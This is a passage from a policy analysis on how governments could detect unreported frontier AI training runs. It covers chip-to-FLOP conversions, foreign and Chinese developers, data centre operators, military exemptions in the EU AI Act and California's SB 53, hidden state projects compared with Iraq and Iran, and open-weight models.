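Legal thresholds are set in operations, while evidence from outside a company usually concerns chips or power. Comparing the two requires knowing how many operations a chip performs during a training run. This is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation (the average fraction of that speed it achieves) and by the length of the run.

The earlier figure of 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP assumed 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, one H100-equivalent then performs:

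10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5×10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this result gives the 29,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 needs about 2,900. The utilisation and the 100 days are round assumptions, and the number of chips is inversely proportional to each. A developer that trains for 200 days needs half as many chips, and one that achieves only 20 percent utilisation needs twice as many. The calculation covers a single successful run and excludes experiments and failed attempts.

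The peak speed is also uncertain, because a chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform 1.98×10^15. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres, which covers an estimated 46 percent of world capacity, uses the 8-bit speed because most frontier training runs, as far as the researchers know, now use 8-bit numbers. If utilisation stays at 40 percent, using the 8-bit speed roughly halves the number of chips.

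| Size of training run | Chips for 100 days, 16-bit | Chips for 100 days, 8-bit | Share of 16 million operating chips (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 150 | 0.002% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,500 | 0.02% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 15,000 | 0.2% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.8% |

The 16-bit column is the more cautious choice for judging whether a developer could have trained a given model, because it gives a lower estimate of the developer's computing power. The 8-bit column is safer for judging how small a hidden project could be.

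These are H100-equivalents, so a developer with newer chips would need fewer of them. Based on figures in Epoch AI's documentation, a chip in Nvidia's GB200 system counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11,400 GB200 chips. Those chips and the rest of the computing equipment would draw about 24 megawatts, compared with 42 megawatts for 29,000 H100s. The conversion compares chips only by peak speed, although they also differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers such conversions most accurate for training, which usually depends more on raw speed than running a model does.

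In the earlier example, a firm with 500 H100-equivalents would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while the state project with 1.5 million could in theory reach it in two days. The conversion also shows that a small share of world compute does not rule out large training runs. One percent of 16 million H100-equivalents is 160,000, enough for five runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, and no current estimate of the world total is accurate to within one percent.

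## Companies in states outside the system

Foreign companies are the easiest unreported developers to find, because most want customers and announce their models. To count them, one can take a list of large models, note where each developer is headquartered, and remove those that must report to a participating state.

### Twelve companies in four countries

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 companies. The table groups the companies by headquarters location and shows which authority could require a report on a new model of the same size.

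| Headquarters | Companies (models above 10^25 FLOP) | Who could require a report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | The EU, if the model is on offer there; California, only above 10^26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | China, for public services that could influence opinion; the EU, if the model is on offer there |
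| France | Mistral (2) | The EU, once the model is on the market |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | Only the EU, if the model is on offer there |

Small errors in the compute estimates could change the count. The estimates are 1.1×10^25 FLOP each for Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and 1.2×10^25 for one of Zhipu's two models. If these are slightly too high, three of the five Chinese and Saudi models, including the only one from the Gulf, could fall below the 10^25 threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and in its own tests this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would have put one Alibaba model at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9×10^24. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it.

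The researchers searched recent releases by leading laboratories, benchmark rankings (including two that focus on Chinese models) and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This search finds companies that publish their work, so it would miss a company that trained a large model for its own factories and told nobody.

The list is also about 18 months old, and Chinese companies have bought more chips since. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in recent months. With that many chips, each company could run three 100-day training runs of 10^25 FLOP each at the same time. Probably well over three Chinese companies can therefore train at this scale.

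None of the 33 models comes from South Korea, Japan, India, Russia or Israel. South Korea seems the closest to producing one. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reproduces figures from Stanford University's annual survey of AI, which lists five notable models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, 31 from China, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP, so a Korean company could train a model several times larger than Aramco's, sell it only at home, and owe no safety report.

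Japan, once a leader in supercomputing, now plays a marginal role in AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). India may have the capacity to train a large model before it has developed one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) identifies over $10 billion of existing or planned data centre projects there with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. For Russia and Israel, nearly the only evidence is their absence from Epoch AI's list. That absence is weaker evidence in Russia's case, because international rankings are a poor guide to companies that sell mainly at home.

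### Seven to one or nine to one

China has a quarter of the companies on the list but a much smaller share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an estimate based on customs records and Chinese production data. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If the same proportions held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then.

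Those shares imply an American advantage of about seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts it at nine to one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts it between nine and twelve to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent and China 12 percent, or about six to one.

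Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each estimate counts. The five American companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute keep some of it abroad, so a count by owner gives the United States a larger share than a count by location does. The unit also matters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent when measured by electrical power, which overstates the computing capacity of a country whose chips do less work per watt. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Together, these estimates put China at between 6 and 12 percent of the world total.

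Parrack asks whether the United States could deliberately slow its frontier research without falling behind, and estimates research speed from compute. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because doubling the number of experiments does not double the pace of discovery, Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The Chinese counterpart must be one of the larger ones, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

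Parrack uses the full nine-to-one compute ratio for running finished models. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the American companies kept theirs separate. This possibility matters a good deal for monitoring. China had a tenth of the chips operating at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million, so a pooled Chinese project would have roughly equalled OpenAI, the largest American developer, even though China was far behind the United States overall.

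Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. AI Frontiers calculates that American rules released in January could allow as many as 2 million H200 sales to China, about doubling the stock China had at the end of 2025. China's own chip production is a smaller worry for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

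The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack estimates that America's research lead is only a few months, and accepts that it would be largely illusory if China could steal model weights or distil American models. So a monitoring system without China would miss about a tenth of the world's compute, but some of the models it missed would be only months behind the best.

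### Three possible memberships

The cases below count compute in the country where the chips are and developers in the country where they have their headquarters. The close allies are Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

| Members | World compute outside (estimate) | H100-equivalents outside, end of 2025 (estimate) | Companies outside, from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
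| United States, EU and close allies | About 17% (range 10–23%) | 2.7 million (1.6–3.7 million) | 4: ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Aramco |
| The same with China | About 7% (range 0–13%) | 1.0 million (0–2.1 million) | 1: Aramco |
| All but a few small states | About 1% (assumed) | 0.16 million | None |

The American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI's customs data. For Europe the table uses 5 percent, which Europe 2031 assumes for 2031 and is not a measurement of today's share. That leaves 13 percent for the rest of the world, which the available figures don't divide between allies and others. The central estimates assume that half of it is in allied countries, and the ends of the ranges assume that all or none of it is.

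The company counts are minimums, for the reasons given above, and the first row is the most likely to be too low. A stricter definition of the frontier would lower the counts. On Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both companies are American, so at that threshold no known company was outside any of the three systems in mid-2025.

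China's entry would close more of the gap than the compute figures suggest. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Judging by published models, the 7 percent of chips outside a system that includes China would therefore mostly be used for something other than training notable models. Their owners could still use them to train a frontier model.

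The 1 percent in the last row depends on which small states stay out. Europe 2031 lists planned multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States, Europe and China that total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. If Europe's 21 gigawatts is 5 percent of world capacity, the world total is about 420 gigawatts, and a single five-gigawatt site would exceed 1 percent of it. One small state with cheap energy and a willing investor could therefore affect the estimate more than dozens of states with neither.

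All three cases assume that the United States adopts a national reporting duty, which it now lacks. Without one, the unreported share would rise by up to 72 percentage points, depending on how much U.S. states and the EU still learned about American companies.

### Moving the company or only the training run

If some states stayed outside the system, a developer in a participating state could escape its reporting duty by moving its headquarters to one of them, or by keeping its headquarters and training its model in a data centre there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the location of headquarters and the location of activity across the whole AI industry. They find that companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's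 territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a site in a country is enough to establish that its government controls the activity.

Moving a training run is relatively cheap because a developer can rent chips instead of buying them. Buying the 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $640 million and $870 million at 2025 prices. Renting them for 100 days at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, and the developer's staff could stay where they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many operators offer cloud access. Crawford reports that some Chinese companies already use computing power without taking delivery of any chips. American export controls give them a reason to do so, but a company avoiding a reporting duty could use the same method.

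Moving the whole company is harder. Its researchers, investors and customers would have to follow or accept the change, and it would still have to file reports in any participating state whose law applies to sales there. Current reporting duties give a company little reason to leave, because they mostly require documents and summaries. A treaty that required approval for each large run, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would give developers a much stronger motive.

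A developer would disappear from the system completely only if its headquarters, its data centre, the company operating that data centre and its market were all outside the participating states. The data centre operator is the least obvious of these and possibly the most useful to a government trying to find the developer.

### What the operator's government could learn

Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched for each country's projects in news articles, government announcements and industry reports, then recorded who ran each facility or provided its cloud services. Few projects had published chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The projects were worth $360 billion in total.

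American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by value. Projects with no identified operator made up another 36 percent of the value, and American companies operated three quarters of the rest. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects and 5 percent by value, which the researchers consider an underestimate because information on China is scarce.

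Under the nationality principle in international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The US government could therefore ask an American cloud company about a customer in a non-participating state. The company would know who was paying, how many chips they rented and for how long, which is enough to flag a possible training run of 10^26 FLOP. It might not know whether the customer was training a model or running one.

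If China stays outside the system, about 6.5 percent of the world's compute is in other nonmember states. If American companies also operate 48 percent of that compute, the United States could ask them about roughly 3 percent of the world total, and the share beyond any member's reach would fall from about 17 percent to 14. This estimate is rough because the 48 percent comes from a sample that includes Europe and China. If China joined, it could ask its own companies about a smaller additional amount, mainly in parts of Africa and South Asia. Chinese companies accounted for all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator in eight countries, and American companies accounted for all of it in 26.

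The figures are also becoming dated, because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. At the 3.3-fold annual growth reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute more than quadrupled between then and the end of 2025. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control. The host country may object, and the operator may resist. Data-access laws let a government ask about particular records, but regular reports on large foreign customers would require a new duty on cloud companies.

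### What might bring states in

Participating states would have a strong offer for countries that want to build data centres but make no chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so the United States and its partners could supply chips on condition that the buyer's government adopts a reporting duty. Trade terms could also help. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that democracies fast-track one another's infrastructure investments and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. They could extend the fast track to any country that accepted the standards.

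Chips are a weaker inducement for China. According to the Reuters report that Crawford cites, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is nearly a third of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. A government that is holding back that many chips is unlikely to open its companies' records to obtain more.

American writers disagree about how to use the compute lead. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle Chinese AI development and to use that threat to bring China to a mutual deal. Anthropic expects engagement with China on safety to be most likely if the United States tightens export controls and defends its lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese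 developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends. Both positions rely on American strength as leverage, but Goldstein and Salib's argument implies that China has little reason to agree if it expects the United States to keep its lead forever.

A reporting system would be less demanding than a slowdown, because it does not hold any country at its current rank. But it would still require China to tell the governments that restrict its chip supply how much training its companies do. Chinese writers have considered how to check claims without giving away secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous tests of dangerous capabilities before release and tamper-evident records of what a model does afterwards. Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without exposing a model's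 weights or data.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors and was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, goes further into the practicalities. It first turns broad aims into specific claims that the other side can check, then sets out three complementary approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Cryptographic evidence of the kind Dong describes would fit the approach based on proof. The paper is intended as an aid to dialogue, and it notes that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The two countries could therefore develop shared verification together, but neither yet has a finished system to offer the other.

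Choosing a forum may be as difficult as the technology. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a World Internet Conference report that proposes a UN-centred framework for frontier risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper. The Cyberspace Administration, which receives China's algorithm filings, organises the conference. The Carnegie Endowment instead proposes that democracies dominate the AI industry together. An alliance founded for that purpose could adopt common reporting standards quickly, but China would have good reason not to join it later.

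China has at least created an institution that foreign governments can talk to. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts this with Washington's turn towards deregulation that year. Researchers stayed in contact, and in March 2026 a group from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI.

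Government talks have moved more slowly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting. The American think tank IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

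Even if China signed, other members might doubt its reports. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that regulators there can lack the independence or power to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it also notes that the IAEA inspects China's civil nuclear power sector alongside two Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries. Those inspections are based on a treaty, and no comparable agreement on AI exists. Until one does, a government estimating its blind spot should use the table's first row and count China as outside the system.

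## State-run and military projects

The armed forces, intelligence agencies and public laboratories of participating states can also train models without reporting it, so an estimate that counts only foreign companies will be incomplete. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an American state project using a small part of it could be larger than the whole AI industry of many countries outside the reporting system.

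### Exemptions for defence and national security

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both ministries and private contractors. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the exclusion in place. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, justifies the exclusion for defence on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy has a special character.

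The word "exclusively" limits the military exclusion. A company that sells one large model to both an army and the public must still notify the European Commission of it. A defence ministry that trains a model for its own use does not have to, because it never puts the model on the market. Article 2 also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so most of the ministry's work would fall outside the Act even without the military exclusion.

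The boundary of national security is less clear. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, warns that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. An interior ministry that used one model for both counter-terrorism and ordinary policing would have some freedom to classify it as either.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, included similar exemptions in its convention on AI. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence". A state also "shall not be required to apply" it to national security activities, although these must still respect international law. According to the European Commission (2025), the defence exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's Statute. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the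 national security exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the work, as in the EU. Each member must report on how it applies the convention, but can leave out its army and intelligence services.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise excludes public agencies. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer under the law, which defines the term to cover individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. The law also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps fund.

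California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), does not define "person", but it could not bind a federal agency under any definition. It can still impose reporting duties on a company that works for one. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company need not assess the danger of a lawful military operation that uses its model. However, it must report the incident if it loses control of the model during that operation and someone is hurt. The company may also redact its public documents to protect national security, provided it keeps the full versions for five years.

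Under its broadest exception, near the end of the statute, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A Pentagon contract that prohibited a company from disclosing a model's existence could therefore override the duty to report on it. California might not learn of this, because the contract itself could be secret.

### Bought, adapted and home-made models

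How much a company's report would reveal about a state project depends on who trained the model. If a ministry buys a commercial model, the company's report can cover the training but will contain little about how the ministry uses it. If the ministry has the model trained further on secret data, the report may describe only the original model. If a government trains its own model from the start, there is no company to file a report.

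The best-documented purchases are American. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. On 1 May 2026 the department made agreements with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It left out Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use. By September the department was also adding ChatGPT and Grok to an internal platform for 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access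 to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

These purchases add almost nothing to the unreported training compute, because the companies trained the models for the commercial market. But they do affect the capability gap, because a military with the leading commercial models on its secret networks is not months behind the frontier, even if it has never trained a model.

In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. The claim comes from a rival government, and a mention in a tender does not prove that anyone deployed the model. But because DeepSeek publishes its weights, China's military could run them on its own machines without buying anything from the company or letting it know. Even a complete report from DeepSeek to Beijing might then omit the military use.

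Adapted models are harder to document. In March 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, described a Pentagon plan to let companies train their models on classified military data. Until then, the models could read such data but could not be trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would produce separate versions for military use only. Both articles rely on reporting by MIT Technology Review, and there is no public confirmation that the classified training has begun.

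SB 53 would give California only a partial view of such a version. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it makes a substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, such as the Pentagon. But the duty does not apply if the handover is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, which might describe a copy sent for further training. The national security redactions and the contract exception could conceal the rest.

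The extra training would also barely register in a count of compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights) and each token of text, where a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a company trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of intelligence reports. That would take:

6 × (2×10^11) × (10^11) = 1.2×10^23 operations

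This is about a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, but it could make the model much better at military work or remove some of its safeguards.

A dispute over OpenAI's contract shows how little outsiders can establish about such changes. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause asking for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause, that the department removed it, and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies'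 contracts for classified networks.

In March 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The model's training compute is not public. No law required the unit to tell a regulator about the project, so journalists learned of it from people who knew about it.

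Some public bodies train models from scratch and publish the details. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 6×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's notification threshold. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, it could perform almost 9×10^26 operations in 100 days, enough for a government to train a frontier-sized model without renting chips.

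No well-documented case has surfaced of a defence ministry or intelligence agency training a frontier-scale model from scratch. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the exemptions that free these agencies from reporting would also keep a classified training project out of official records.

### How large a national project could be

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what such a programme could achieve by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start it, pool private-sector AI resources and spend a share of national income similar to that spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They did not predict that this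 would happen or specify how secret the programme would be.

Berg and Ho's first calculation starts from the budgets of past state projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak and Apollo cost 0.8 percent, which today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips bought with this money could perform 1.2×10^29 operations in 100 days.

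A separate calculation projects Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes one project gets most of the chips. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3×10^29 operations. The headline estimate of 2×10^29 lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025 and 10,000 times GPT-4's training run.

Berg and Ho estimated the electricity demand at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 would add 8.8 gigawatts, so they concluded that power would not be the main constraint. Their demand figure looks too low. They assumed 40 percent utilisation, and the total seems to work only if a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed also draws only 40 percent of its power. A chip in a training run draws much more than that, because moving data and waiting for other chips also use electricity.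 Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, or about 22 with the GB200 systems described earlier.

The chip estimate, however, now looks too low. American buyers had about 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, if the country's 72 percent share applies to the 20 million sold. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, it will pass 27 million in the second half of this year, more than a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected.

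The companies have not combined those chips, and OpenAI, the largest user, had fewer than 2 million at the end of 2025. Their largest training runs are also far smaller than 10^29 operations, at about 10^27 by David Sacks's figure. A national project would stand out mainly because it concentrated the chips. Berg and Ho found that consolidation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute without extra money.

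This is an upper bound on the size of a state project, not an estimate of how large a project a state could hide. If the US government took over most of the country's AI chips, cloud customers would lose their service and shareholders would demand an explanation. The project could still fall outside national reporting duties, because no company would have to report its training runs, but other governments would know that it existed.

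### Could a state hide a large project?

Even a smaller secret project would need chips, people and electricity that are hard to obtain quietly. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could build a secure national project. They found that the government would depend on private laboratories for expertise, on Taiwan for chips and on China for many data centre components. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris want the government to prepare for such a project, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

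Staffing may be the tightest constraint on a secret project. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, who would have trouble getting a security clearance. The project would have to recruit from the remaining researchers, whose colleagues would notice if many of them suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs. The Pentagon's contracts with four companies suggest that it relies on their engineers, although it could buy some models openly and train others in secret.

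A state also has advantages that a company lacks. It controls military bases and nuclear laboratories that already have guards, restricted airspace and their own power supply. It can order suppliers to serve it first. The Manhattan Project used the highest priority rating to obtain materials, and Berg and Ho note that the US government invoked the Defense Production Act, its current priority law, more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. A state can also place secret work inside a commercial data centre, alongside ordinary customers' work.

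*Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS and written by a former fellow there, applies a similar argument to China. It suggests that Beijing could pool chips into clusters of 100,000 or more and conceal them at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near large dams, where heavy electricity use is normal. The United States might then discover a major advance one or two years late. This is conjecture, and the paper identifies no such site. China does have an official programme, launched in 2022, to link computing centres across the country into one network, with a public target of 300 exaflops (3×10^20 operations a second) by 2025. That is between 75,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which number format the target assumes. The paper warns that the target could be a deliberate distraction.

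The smelter example allows a rough estimate of what a state could hide. A large smelter can use 500 megawatts, enough to power about 345,000 chips in the H100 systems described earlier, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 systems. The table compares this with the other state projects, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation.

| Project | H100-equivalents | Share of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025 | Operations in 100 days |
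|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, as announced | 250,000 | 1.6% | 9×10^26 |
| Hidden site using 500 megawatts | 345,000–600,000 | 2–4% | 1.2–2.1×10^27 |
| State takeover of the largest known data centre | 1.5 million | 9% | 5×10^27 |
| US national project at the end of 2027 | 27 million | More than the whole total | 9×10^28 |

A single hidden site could therefore complete a run as large as those Sacks attributes to the leading models. China's main difficulty would be the chips. The smaller hidden fleet would take more than a fifth of the computing power China had in operation at the end of 2025, and companies that went without those chips might complain or fall visibly behind. Chinese chips also tend to need more electricity for the same work, so the same site could hold less computing power. The United States could divert that many chips much more easily.

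### Iraq, Iran and the limits of the comparison

Nuclear history gives some idea of how long a state can conceal a large technical programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began to develop uranium enrichment. It relied mainly on calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit.

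The secret lasted about nine years and ended only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors much wider access. A defector described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military site. The programme had employed thousands of people and used a method that needs a lot of electricity, but neither its staff nor its power use had exposed it before the war. This counts against the view that staff and power demand will quickly reveal a secret AI project.

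Iran's case is less discouraging. The country began its centrifuge programme in 1985 and kept it from the IAEA for about 17 years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the site of a large enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited the following February. Iran's small experiments had stayed hidden for well over a decade, but the plant became public roughly two years after construction began, before it had enriched any uranium. An AI project might follow the same pattern, with a few hundred chips staying hidden much longer than a few hundred thousand.

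Both governments had safeguards agreements with the IAEA, so once evidence of a site emerged, the agency could ask why the government had not declared it. A monitoring body could not ask that about a military AI project that its government had no duty to declare.

Enriched uranium also leaves physical evidence. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found particles of enriched uranium that Iran's declarations did not account for. After a training run, a data centre contains the same chips as before, and its operators can erase the records. Training a model can also be faster than building a bomb. Iraq had not built one after nine years, whereas a state with enough chips could train a model in 100 days. If outsiders found the site two years later, the state could already have completed several runs.

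In other respects AI is harder to hide. Chipmakers keep records of what they sell, while Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts through a black market. A hidden stock of chips would also quickly fall behind. If world computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a stock with 2.2 percent of the total would have about 0.3 percent after two years without new chips. A state that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep diverting new chips, and each delivery would be another chance of discovery.

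In its planning, a government could allow for one undiscovered state site that has 2 to 4 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 and stays hidden for one to two years. The size comes from the smelter example, and the duration fits both the CSIS conjecture and the time it took to expose Natanz. The duration is an assumption rather than an upper limit, since Iraq's case lasted nine years.

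## Open-weight developers and those who build on their models

An open-weight model is public from the day of its release, so a government does not have to search for it as it would for a secret military project. DeepSeek published R1 under its own name in January 2025. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Both companies acted openly, but the information missing from the public record differs between original developers and those who modify their models.

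The original developers are mostly well-known companies, many of them Chinese. If one of them files no report, a monitoring body can still download the model, but it lacks information about how the company trained the model and what dangers the company found in testing. Those who modify published models are far more numerous. Some are companies like Perplexity, but many use pseudonyms or never publish their work, so the monitoring body may not know they exist.

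### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act covers both original developers and those who modify their models, but it requires little of most of them. As a rough test, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of open-source models can be exempt from keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

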